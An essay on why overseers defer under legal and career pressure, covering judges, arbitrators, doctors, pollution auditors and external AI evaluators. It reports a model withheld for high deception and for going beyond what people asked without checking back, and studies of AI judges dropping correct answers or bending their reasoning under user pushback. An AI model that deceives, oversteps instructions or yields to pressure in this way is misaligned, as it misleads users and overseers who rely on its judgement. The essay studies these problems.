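Evaluators who work without an invitation have more reason to fear a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that some researchers feared a company would suspend their accounts or take legal action if they tested its models or published what they found. In 2023, the social media company X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate after the nonprofit published critical research about hate speech on the platform. The nonprofit had to defend itself until a judge dismissed the case the following year.

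### Criticism from an evaluator that needs access

METR has nonetheless criticised Anthropic in public several times. In May, METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

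METR published this original review alongside an updated one that reflected the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, with an appendix on the differences. This is a good safeguard against giving way, because readers can check whether METR softened its criticism after Anthropic responded.

The August report led to a sharper disagreement. Anthropic said in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a speed-up above two described as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

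The public wording was literally consistent with 1.97 but suggested a more comfortable margin. In November, METR said publicly that the report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

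So an evaluator can depend on a company for access and still contradict it. These examples don't rule out milder deference, though. Both times, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or presentation but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Criticism of that kind is probably the easiest for a company to accept. But METR may have been right about the risk. In May, it said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone, and that other evidence had persuaded it.

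The finding about acceleration may also have been easier for Anthropic to accept than it looks. Brinsa notes that in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. A finding that Anthropic's models were less safe than it claimed would be a harder test of METR's independence.

Anthropic's control had a clearer effect on the evidence that readers could see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and Brinsa quotes METR's warning that readers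 had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That matters because the judgement was difficult. Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but 1.3 times or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. An evaluator who wanted to please the company could choose a number near the bottom of such a range without writing anything false. There is no sign that METR did this, but readers without the evidence can't check.

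Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report said so.

Criticism could also discourage companies from being open. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic voluntarily revealed a lot in its August report, some of it alarming. If a company that shows evaluators more gets worse headlines than one that shows them nothing, an evaluator might hold back some criticism so that the company keeps sharing information. That would be partly self-protective, but it could also be a sensible way to learn more about the models.

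### A company that refused itself

The people who test models inside a company depend on it for their wages as well as for access. Yet OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

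This shows that a company's own overseers don't always give way. But it is only one decision, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the safety staff had to argue for it or how many doubtful models they had let through before. The *Wall Street Journal* article that broke the news earlier the same day can't have caused the decision, because the company had already scrapped the release.

Fear of being blamed for a harmful release could have contributed to the decision about Astra. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general did so on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The eight later suits came too late to explain the decision, and the complaints mainly concern harm to the chatbot's users, not a model that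 deceives its users or exceeds its instructions.

But the lawsuits do raise *d*, the threshold model's term for the personal cost of permitting something. That cost used to be small compared with the revenue a company lost by delaying a product. If the states win, executives should become more willing to listen to safety staff who want to hold a model back. Executives might also become too cautious, as the credit-rating agencies seem to have done after Congress increased their liability.

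### AI judges that change their answer

Because students object mostly to harsh marks, an AI judge that tends to accept objections will give marks that drift upwards.

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested how eight models respond to objections. Each model answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. The researchers picked questions on which another model had given a different answer, then presented that answer as a user's objection. The model's first answer was correct in about half the cases, and the objection was correct in the rest.

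For comparison, they also showed each model the question with both answers side by side and asked it to choose the better one. These are the average shares of answers that the models gave up:

| How the other answer reached the model | Right answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side by side, with nobody objecting | 31% | 56% |
| Formal objection with full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
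| Formal objection with only an answer | 16% | 32% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% |

When the models judged both answers side by side, with no user objecting, they still abandoned 31% of their right answers through ordinary mistakes. When a user presented the same reasoning as an objection, the share rose to 45%, so about 14 percentage points come from how the disagreement was presented. One model, GPT-4o mini, showed the opposite pattern and kept its right answers more often when a user objected.

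The most effective objection, "The answer should be C", gave no argument but made models abandon three-quarters of their right answers. A formal objection that also gave only an answer did so 16% of the time. Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the formal version also reminded the model to consider its earlier analysis. Models also varied widely, with GPT-4.1 abandoning 47% of its right answers after the blunt objection and Llama 3.3 abandoning 98%.

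A model should sometimes change its answer when challenged. The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. If half of the first answers had been right, even the blunt objection would have raised the share of right answers to about 59%, and the side-by-side comparison would have raised it to 62%.

Giving way is more dangerous when a judge is usually right. Suppose 80% of its first answers are right, someone objects to all of them, and it gives way at the rates in the table. Only 38% of its answers would be right after the blunt objection, compared with 66% after a side-by-side comparison. At these rates, the blunt objection lowers accuracy whenever more than about 55% of the judge's first answers are right. This is only an illustration, since a better judge might also give way less often. But it shows why an experiment with equal numbers of good and bad objections can make giving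 way look harmless.

The models that Kim and Khashabi tested are well out of date, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current ones, but the problem persisted in later research. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a paper on how stable AI judges are under pressure, cites a 2026 experiment by Sokol and colleagues in which models eventually abandoned even basic facts during adversarial conversations. It also cites a 2025 finding by Yao and colleagues that AI agents debating each other can agree too readily and do worse than a single agent, so AI can give way to objections from other AI as well as from people.

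A model can also give way without changing its verdict. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) examined models that answer questions about images, and counted separately how often a user's wrong claim changed the answer and how often it changed the reasoning. Sometimes a model kept its original answer but reworked its reasoning towards the claim instead of checking the claim against the image. A count of reversed answers alone would miss these cases.

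However, it is hard to measure reliably. The researchers used two AI judges to label the responses and a third to break ties, and the first two disagreed on at least one label in about a fifth of cases. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) likewise concludes that reasoning reduces models' tendency to agree with users but can also mask it. Similarly, models in Kim and Khashabi's transcripts seldom apologised for changing their answers and instead altered or dropped their earlier reasoning to fit the user's answer.

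### Training that rewards agreement

AI judges probably give way because of how developers train them. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen ones. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model becomes more likely to agree. *Jagged Judges* credits Sharma and colleagues with showing that such preference data reinforces giving way.

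This resembles Prendergast's model of officials, in which people complain about only one kind of mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that the answer is C has no reason to rate an AI lower for agreeing.

A model can give way when a user objects because agreement earned better ratings during training, even if it fears nothing and the objection has no consequences for it. Promising the model that nobody will blame it would therefore not address that cause, although it might still change the model's answers, as small changes of wording often do.

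Kim and Khashabi suggest giving the model the two conflicting answers to compare in a new session. Courts do something similar when they assign an appeal to judges who didn't make the original decision. This is easy to do with an AI judge, but it only helps if the operator stops the losing side from arguing in the new session until the model gives way there too.

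## Which legal rules have reduced defensive behaviour?

The most direct way to stop overseers from fearing lawsuits is to bar people from suing them. Judges have this protection almost everywhere, and American courts have debated at length whether judges need it.

### Judges nobody can sue

In 1961, police in Jackson, Mississippi, arrested a group of Black and white Episcopal clergymen who had entered a bus terminal's whites-only waiting room. A local judge convicted them and gave each the maximum sentence of four months in jail and a $200 fine. One of them won his appeal, the other cases were dropped, and clergymen from the group sued both the police and the judge.

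In *Pierson v. Ray* (1967), the US Supreme Court majority held that the plaintiffs couldn't sue the judge for damages over their convictions, even if he had acted maliciously or corruptly. It reasoned that a judge has to decide every case brought before him, including those that arouse the most intense feelings, and that a higher court can correct his mistakes. If losing parties could also sue him, this would lead not to "principled and fearless decision-making but to intimidation".

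The police got less protection. They could escape liability only if they had acted in good faith and with good grounds for the arrest, so they had to defend their reasons before a jury. Nahmod Law's *An Updated Section 1983 Primer (9)* (2025) lists judges, legislators and prosecutors as the officials with absolute immunity in such civil rights suits.

Justice William Douglas dissented. He agreed that judges shouldn't have to pay for honest mistakes, but he wanted people to be able to sue a judge who knowingly helped the police convict someone unjustly. The majority worried that any angry loser can allege malice, so an honest judge would still have to defend himself. Douglas quoted a nineteenth-century English judge, Alexander Cockburn, who had predicted that such suits would be very rare and easy to dispose of.

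The two sides disagree partly about how many people would sue and how quickly courts could dismiss the suits, but neither offered data. The small number of suits against judges today can't settle the question, because few people will pay a lawyer to bring a case that immunity is certain to defeat.

The harm from the rule is clearest when an appeal can't correct the mistake. In 1971, an Indiana judge approved a mother's request to have her fifteen-year-old daughter sterilised. He held no hearing, and the girl believed she was having her appendix removed. She learned the truth years later, after she had married and couldn't conceive. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that she couldn't sue him. She couldn't have appealed a decision she didn't know about, and the people living downstream of the factory had the same problem.

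Immunity from lawsuits also does not reduce the fear of being reversed. The federal judges who waited to rule until prosecutors could no longer appeal already had this immunity.

### What England changed for arbitrators

Arbitrators in England have had a similar immunity since 1996, and aren't liable for what they do as arbitrators unless they act in bad faith. Yet when the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, studied arbitration between 2022 and 2023, people still told it that due process paranoia discouraged arbitrators from dismissing weak claims early. This is a reason to doubt that immunity from lawsuits removes the paranoia. Arbitrators fear that a court will annul their award, and immunity doesn't address that fear because they don't pay damages when an award is annulled.

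The UK's *Arbitration Act 2025* narrowed two gaps in arbitrators' immunity and gave them an express power to dismiss hopeless claims. The changes apply to arbitrations that began on or after 1 August 2025.

| Situation | Old law | New law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The arbitrator resigns | She could owe the parties their losses unless a court found the resignation reasonable and excused her | She owes nothing unless someone shows that the resignation was unreasonable |
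| A party asks a court to remove her | Case law suggested she might have to pay the costs of the application | She pays no costs unless she acted in bad faith |
| A party asks her to dismiss a hopeless claim without a full hearing | She probably could, but the statute didn't mention it | She can, unless the parties have agreed otherwise |

The change to removal proceedings addresses fear most directly. Suppose the company that wants a third extension threatens to ask a court to remove the arbitrator for bias if she refuses. Under the old case law, she might have had to pay legal costs herself. In its *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023), the Law Commission warned that an arbitrator could be "cowed into complying with a party's demands" by that prospect. It added that the costs can be significant and that arbitrators can't always insure against them. This liability is purely a matter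 of *c*, the personal cost of refusing in the threshold model, and the Act removes it for any arbitrator who acts in good faith.

The Commission reasoned differently about resignation. An arbitrator sometimes ought to resign, for example to comply with sanctions after a war breaks out, and fear of liability might stop her. But a resignation can also force the parties to appoint someone else and repeat part of the case, so the Commission wanted to keep some liability for unreasonable resignations. This limit also matters for deference, because an arbitrator who could always resign without liability might do so whenever a party became unpleasant. The Commission thought it might be unreasonable to resign just because one party says it has lost faith in the arbitrator.

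An arbitrator can still lose her fees if a court removes her, and her award can still be annulled. Parliament tried to address the risk of annulment by giving arbitrators a new power to dismiss hopeless claims. The Commission thought they probably had this power already, but hoped that an express provision would reassure both arbitrators and the foreign courts that later have to enforce their awards. Arbitrators can use the power when a party has "no real prospect of succeeding", a test English courts already apply in their own cases. They must let the parties comment before adopting a shortened procedure.

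No published data show that arbitrators have become firmer since. Mr Justice Henshaw, the judge in charge of the Commercial Court, mentioned the new Act in his foreword to the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Commercial Court annual report 2024-2025*, but the Act took effect near the end of that legal year. Large arbitrations often last longer than a year, so many of those governed by the Act won't have produced an award yet. Court statistics would also be a poor test, because they count challenges, not the extensions arbitrators refuse. The institutions that administer arbitrations could run a better test by comparing how often tribunals granted late requests in cases that began just before and just after August 2025.

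### A safe harbour for procedural rulings

Another option is to let people challenge a decision but tell courts to defer to it. In *Due Process Paranoia and the Procedural Judgement Rule*, Berger and Jensen (2016) proposed such a safe harbour for arbitrators' decisions about how to run a case. They modelled it on the business judgment rule, which protects company directors.

Under Delaware's version of the business judgment rule, a judge presumes that directors made a decision on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that it was best for the company. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption normally loses, even if the decision turned out disastrously, and the judge doesn't ask whether she would have made the same choice.

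If this rule applied to arbitration, it would protect the arbitrator who refuses the third extension, provided she had heard both sides on the request, had no personal stake in it and honestly thought that refusing was fair. She would lose that protection if she hadn't read the request. A court could still intervene if the refusal left a party with no real chance to present its case, since the New York Convention protects that right.

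One objection to the rule is that courts already behave this way. According to CMS's *Twin duties of fairness and efficiency*, Berger and Jensen themselves found that most national courts rarely interfere with tribunals' procedural decisions, even robust ones. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Singapore's High Court has held that an arbitrator is master of his own procedure as long as he does nothing "manifestly unfair or contrary to natural justice". If the rule mostly describes what courts already do, adopting it won't change many outcomes, and arbitrators may only need to know that courts rarely interfere.

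At a 2021 panel reported by the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (CIArb, 2021), Rémy Gerbay compared a fearful arbitrator to someone lying in bed worrying about a police helicopter overhead. He wants to give arbitrators better data, and he also suggested codifying which practices are acceptable.

Earlier in the event, the organisers had asked the audience what a tribunal should do with a new submission that arrives late and breaks an agreed timetable. Sixty per cent would have admitted it. Repeating the vote after Gerbay presented his findings would have been a small but useful test of whether the data change minds, but nobody did so.

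An arbitrator who knows the odds perfectly may still want to avoid the trouble of a failed challenge. A formal safe harbour could reduce that trouble, which information alone can't do. If a court only had to check whether she had considered the request honestly and on an informed basis, it could reject a weak challenge in weeks instead of examining the whole history of the case. Because the benefit would come from this speed, a safe harbour would be of little use if the court needed a long hearing to decide whether the arbitrator qualified for it.

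The rule would protect lenient rulings as well as firm ones. This wouldn't matter much if arbitrators currently fear only the party they refuse, but the other side would find it harder to complain about a tribunal that granted everything a party asked for. Some such complaints deserve to succeed. Kluwer Arbitration Blog describes a Hong Kong case in which a court annulled an award because the tribunal had allowed claims that were arguably out of time and hadn't properly explained why it rejected that defence. Requiring arbitrators to give short reasons would keep such cases outside the safe harbour, though they would have to write more.

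### Capping what patients can win

American states have run the largest experiments in reducing liability, though they mostly limited how much a patient could win and left doctors open to lawsuits. The usual reform is a cap on damages for pain and suffering, often set at $250,000. If a jury awards $400,000 for lost wages and $600,000 for pain, that cap cuts the total from $1 million to $650,000.

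*Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), by Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan, made caps look promising. They compared elderly patients hospitalised with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 in states that had adopted caps or similar reforms with those in states that hadn't. The reforms reduced spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, and deaths and complications didn't change substantially.

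Most later research did not find savings that large. In 2004, the Congressional Budget Office applied the same method to a broader set of illnesses and found no evidence of savings. By 2009 it accepted that there was a small effect, and estimated that a package of reforms including caps would reduce national health spending by about 0.3% through lower use of care and another 0.2% through cheaper malpractice insurance.

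Nine states adopted damage caps between 2002 and 2005. *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine, Revisited* (2017), by Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman, found no significant change in Medicare spending on hospital care in those states, while Medicare spending on doctors' services and outpatient care rose by about 4%. The paper also found no drop in spending after states adopted caps in the 1980s.

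Ali Moghtaderi, Steven Farmer and Bernard Black (2019) then followed individual patients in *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine: Reexamination with Patient-Level Data*. After damage caps took effect, doctors ordered more of the main imaging tests, and spending on laboratory and radiology tests rose. Heart procedures such as stenting and bypass surgery didn't rise and probably fell. The researchers found no evidence that deaths changed.

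A related study of heart doctors by Farmer, Moghtaderi and colleagues (2018) suggests why these results point in different directions. Doctors in the states with new caps became 24% less likely to start testing for blocked arteries with an angiogram, which involves threading a tube into the arteries. They seem to have used more stress tests instead, although that increase could have been due to chance. A stress test is safer but less conclusive, so perhaps doctors with less to fear were more willing to accept uncertainty. If so, caps changed defensive behaviour in a way that doesn't show up in total spending.

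One reason caps might achieve little is that the doctor's insurer pays the damages with or without a cap. The doctor still spends days with lawyers, worries about her reputation and is listed in the national data bank if the insurer settles. In the example above, the cap saves the insurer $350,000 but barely changes *c* for the doctor deciding whether to order the scan.

That can't be the whole explanation. When Texas adopted a strict cap in 2003, the number of claims also fell sharply, since many cases were no longer worth a lawyer's time. *Will Tort Reform Bend the Cost Curve?* (Paik et al., 2012) compared Texas counties where doctors had faced many claims with counties where they had faced few. Spending should have fallen most where the threat had been greatest, but it didn't. Either doctors hadn't noticed how much safer from lawsuits they were, or they ordered the tests for other reasons,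 including habit and fees.

Texas, Georgia and South Carolina went further in protecting emergency doctors by requiring patients to prove gross negligence. This is much harder than proving an ordinary mistake, so doctors have something close to immunity. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Daniel Waxman and colleagues, 2014) examined about 3.9 million emergency visits and found that the new standard didn't reduce advanced scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Average charges fell by 3.6% in Georgia but didn't fall in the other two.

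The emergency study's result is hard to reconcile with the roughly 5% effect of immunity in military hospitals. Perhaps only complete immunity reassures doctors, since an emergency doctor under the new standard might still have worried that a lawyer would call her mistake gross negligence. Military doctors are also salaried, so they lose no income by skipping a test. The emergency study is a reason not to assume that doctors will become less defensive as soon as the law gives them more protection.

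### Changing what counts as a mistake

Doctors respond more clearly when the law changes what they are supposed to do. Many states used to judge a doctor by what nearby doctors did, and later switched to a national standard. In *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013), Michael Frakes found that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national average. Use fell in states that had been above the average and rose in those that had been below it. Patients' health didn't measurably change.

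That is a much larger response than most studies of caps have found. A cap makes a mistake cost less, but a doctor may never think about the price. By contrast, she learns from a new standard whether a particular test is now expected of her.

A safe harbour tied to clinical guidelines might reduce defensive medicine, but direct evidence is thin. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in a few specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines. Hardly any doctors used the defence in court, so the project provided little evidence on whether it could change how they practise. A guideline can protect a doctor only if it covers her patient, and many patients have several illnesses or unusual symptoms. It can also protect her when she follows outdated advice.

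The way the law divides blame also matters. In many states, a patient injured by several defendants could collect the whole award from any one of them, usually whoever had the most money. Some states changed this so that each defendant paid closer to her own share of the fault. *First Do No Harm?* (Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod, 2008), a study of births, found that this reform reduced both complications of labour and the use of procedures such as caesareans. Caps on damages for pain and suffering increased both. When a doctor pays for her own errors and not for other people's, she has a reason to be careful but less reason to be defensive. The result for caps fits the military study of childbirth, in which doctors performed slightly more caesareans when mothers couldn't sue.

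New Zealand has largely abolished malpractice suits, and since 1974 injured patients have claimed compensation from a public fund instead. Yet when Wayne Cunningham and Susan Dovey (2006) interviewed doctors there who had received complaints, some described practising defensively after the complaints. The interviews show that doctors can fear a complaint to a regulator even where they don't face lawsuits, but not how common defensive practice is or whether it would be worse if patients could sue.

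Making the institution pay instead of the individual doesn't end defensive behaviour. When a soldier's wife sues over care in a US military hospital, she sues the government, because federal law shields the doctor from personal liability. In a study of these hospitals, doctors still seem to have given more intensive treatment to patients who could sue than to patients who couldn't. An institution that has to pay may investigate the doctor or record the case against her, so a lawsuit can still put pressure on her.

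### Does protection make people careless?

All of these rules face the same objection. A threat that makes people defensive may also make them careful, so removing it could do more harm than good.

Medicine has the best evidence on this, and most of it is reassuring. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether greater liability improves care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. But deaths are a crude measure, because most injuries caused by careless doctors aren't fatal.

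In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) used a finer measure, counting preventable hospital injuries, such as infections and objects left inside patients after surgery, in five states that had adopted damage caps. These injuries gradually became more common after the caps, compared with states that had none, so a study that stopped after a year or two could easily miss the change. The slow change is plausible because a hospital facing fewer claims may cut safety staff over several years rather than at once.

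The objection has less force against rules that block only baseless challenges. A threat makes people careful if careful people face it less often. If a losing company will try to have the arbitrator removed however well she handled the case, the threat gives her a reason to give the company what it wants but no reason to handle the case well. Shielding her from the costs of the removal application therefore does little to weaken her incentive to be careful. Immunity for every good-faith mistake weakens that incentive more, because it also protects an arbitrator who barely read the file. She can still lose her appointment and her fees, but only if the parties find out.

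### Auditors who stopped working for their clients

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this trade-off by reducing one pressure on overseers and adding another. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor could lose the client by reporting high pollution, and was unlikely to get caught inventing a reading just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

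The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants over two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, four things changed:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random, so a plant couldn't choose a lenient one.
- A central pool paid them a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings.
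- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully only under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and most of the reduction came from those that had polluted most.

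These auditors were lenient because they depended on their clients, not because they feared appeals or lawsuits. That is closer to capture, and nobody changed their legal liability. But they faced the same incentive as the river official, because only strict decisions had bad consequences for the overseer. Random assignment and central payment removed the penalty for being strict. The repeat measurements made leniency risky, much like Prendergast's suggestion to check permits that nobody had complained about.

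The auditors got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Higher fees alone might have helped some auditors who had previously been paid too little to take proper measurements. The method also relies on a second engineer being able to measure the same chimney again. An arbitrator's refusal of a third extension can't be checked by measurement, so a reviewer would have to judge whether it was reasonable, and the arbitrator might come to fear the reviewer instead.

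## How could liability for AI oversight avoid producing deference?

A hospital is considering an AI system that decides which emergency patients a doctor should see first. A reviewer on its staff has to approve the system before anyone can use it. If she refuses, the company selling it and the managers who want it can complain to her boss. If she approves it and it sends a heart-attack patient to the back of the queue, the patient's family can blame her.

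### Balancing two threats

The threshold model for river permits fits her decision too, with one addition. Let *B* be the personal cost to her of permitting a system that turns out to be harmful. (The earlier *d* fell on every permission, harmful or not.) Permitting then has an expected cost of *p*(*H* + *B*), and refusing still has one of (1 − *p*)*L* + *c*. She refuses only if

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*H* + *L* + *B*)

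Suppose *H* is still 9 and *L* is still 1, and she has two systems to review. One has a 7% chance of being harmful, so the public loses 0.63 on average if she permits it and 0.93 if she refuses. The other has a 20% chance, so the average loss is 1.8 if she permits it and 0.8 if she refuses. She should therefore permit the first and refuse the second.

| Rule | *c* | *B* | She refuses if *p* is above | The 7% system | The 20% system |
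| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only refusals attract challenges | 2 | 0 | 0.30 | Approves | Approves |
| The hospital protects refusals | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | Approves | Refuses |
| Only harmful permissions attract liability | 0 | 20 | 0.03 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Both threats | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | Approves | Refuses |
| Both threats, with heavier liability | 2 | 50 | 0.05 | Refuses | Refuses |

Two threats can therefore cancel out, but only in the right proportion. Here *B* has to be ten times *c*, because the overseer incurs *c* every time she refuses but incurs *B* only if she approves a system that turns out to be harmful, and at the right threshold the chance of harm is one in ten.

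That proportion changes with the stakes. If a harmful system would do 99 units of damage instead of 9, she should refuse it whenever *p* is above 0.01. With *c* at 2 and *B* at 20, she refuses only when *p* is above 0.025, and *B* would have to be 200 to lower that threshold to 0.01. A hospital that punishes every wrongful approval equally will therefore make her too lenient about the most dangerous systems.

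She also has to judge both threats correctly. If she expects to lose 4 by refusing when she would really lose 2, her threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.17. If the threats were a tenth as large, the same twofold overestimate would raise it only to 0.12. Small threats are therefore safer than large ones, even when the large ones balance.

The model so far leaves out effort. When effort is ignored, protecting refusals looks best because it produces the right threshold without any balancing. Suppose the overseer cares about the public's losses a tenth as much as her own. With a week of testing, she could find out for certain whether the 20% system is harmful, but she counts the effort as a loss of 0.5. Testing would reduce the public's average loss by 0.8, because she would no longer have to refuse a system that is probably harmless. She values that reduction at only 0.08, so if she faces no threats,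 she skips the testing and refuses.

Either threat alone also gives her no reason to test the system. If only refusals can hurt her, she will approve it whatever she finds. She can safely refuse without testing if only harmful permissions can hurt her. With both threats in place, *c* at 2 and *B* at 20, testing saves her about 1.7, mostly because she avoids a fight over refusing a harmless system. The best argument for keeping some threat on both sides is that it gives her a reason to find out whether the system is harmful.

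### Protecting the person who refuses

The hospital could promise not to discipline her for a refusal made in good faith, and its contract with the seller could bar the seller from suing her. But she could then refuse systems because she dislikes the seller or wants less work, and the patients whom those systems would have helped see a doctor sooner would not know it.

The hospital can address much of this by protecting the overseer from lawsuits and discipline while leaving her decision open to challenge. The seller could still ask someone to reverse her refusal, just as a losing party can appeal a judge's ruling but can't sue the judge. Her career is harder to protect, because a boss who can't discipline her can still promote someone else and never mention the refusal.

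Existing proposals protect people who report wrongdoing more clearly than people who refuse to approve a system. In June 2026, two members of Congress released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, it would bar AI companies from retaliating against employees who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law, and employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. This protection probably wouldn't cover a reviewer who refuses to approve a dangerous but lawful system, because she hasn't reported a violation.

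Outside researchers can't refuse anything, but a critical finding can get them into similar trouble. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and respect users' privacy.

Under the proposal, a company also wouldn't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic kept that judgement for themselves in their protections for security research. A researcher can't rely on protection that the company can withdraw when a finding embarrasses it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained somewhat unclear.

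Longpre and colleagues also describe a subtler kind of defensive decision, in which researchers may study harmless text prompts instead of offensive images because they are more likely to lose their accounts over the images. The evidence comes from informal conversations among colleagues, which left out anyone too worried to do such research at all.

### Checking approvals at random

The hospital could ask a second reviewer to recheck a random tenth of the approvals without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Wrongly approving a case would then be risky for the first reviewer before any patient gets hurt, just as the repeat measurements made misreporting risky for the auditors in Gujarat.

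In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest something similar for outside audits of leading AI companies. They want a new body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that inspects American financial auditors. Among other methods, they suggest that this body have a separate auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

Random checks work much better if the hospital also reduces the pressure against refusing. Suppose the second reviewer checks a tenth of approvals and spots 80% of the harmful systems she checks. A wrongful approval then has an 8% chance of being discovered, so the penalty has to be 250 for *B* to reach 20. If the first reviewer loses only 0.2 instead of 2 by refusing, *B* needs to be only 2, and a penalty of 25 is enough.

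Two competent reviewers can disagree about whether an AI system is safe, and it is hard to know which of them is right. If they disagree about one system in five, a hospital that punishes a reviewer whenever a second reviewer disagrees will regularly punish careful people, who may learn to guess what the second reviewer will think. Punishing reviewers only for skipping tests or ignoring evidence would be safer.

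Brundage and colleagues want funders to measure how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. That rate would help show whether to base penalties on a repeated audit.

The Great American AI Act would allow some repeat audits, but not random ones. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the head of a federal AI standards centre could order more audits when necessary, for example to validate earlier findings or after a serious incident. An auditor who approves a dangerous system could still feel fairly safe as long as nothing goes visibly wrong.

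### A safe harbour for good records

The hospital could instead protect both approvals and refusals if the reviewer follows a written procedure. She might have to test the system on past patients' records, consult emergency doctors and write down her reasons. Unlike unconditional protection for refusals, this gives her a reason to evaluate the system before deciding.

The required work may be the wrong work, though. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn an audit into box-ticking, and that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months. The reviewer could run every required test, approve a system with abilities the tests don't cover, and keep her protection from liability.

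The hospital could withdraw the protection if she knew about a serious risk that the procedure missed. But then a lawyer could always argue that she knew, which brings back some of the fear. Brundage and colleagues accept a similar compromise for auditors. They reject blanket immunity and would require auditors to show, if challenged, that they had met the conditions.

Refusals and approvals should also require about the same amount of paperwork. If the hospital's procedure required ten pages for a refusal and one for an approval, it would push a busy reviewer towards approving even if it removed all her fear.

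### Making the company pay

Another option is to make the company that built or uses the system, not the reviewer, pay for the harm. This makes the reviewer less likely to become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for the machine's failures, and it puts the cost of a wrongful permission on a party that can redesign the system.

The EU has moved in this direction with its revised Product Liability Directive, which updates 1985 rules that let consumers claim compensation for damage from defective products. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable, even if it wasn't at fault, for harm to people but not for money they lose.

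No-fault liability has an advantage for oversight because an injured patient has to show that the product was defective, but not that anyone was careless. If the patient had to prove carelessness, the reviewer's notes would be an obvious place to look for evidence, and the reviewer would have a reason to write them for a future judge.

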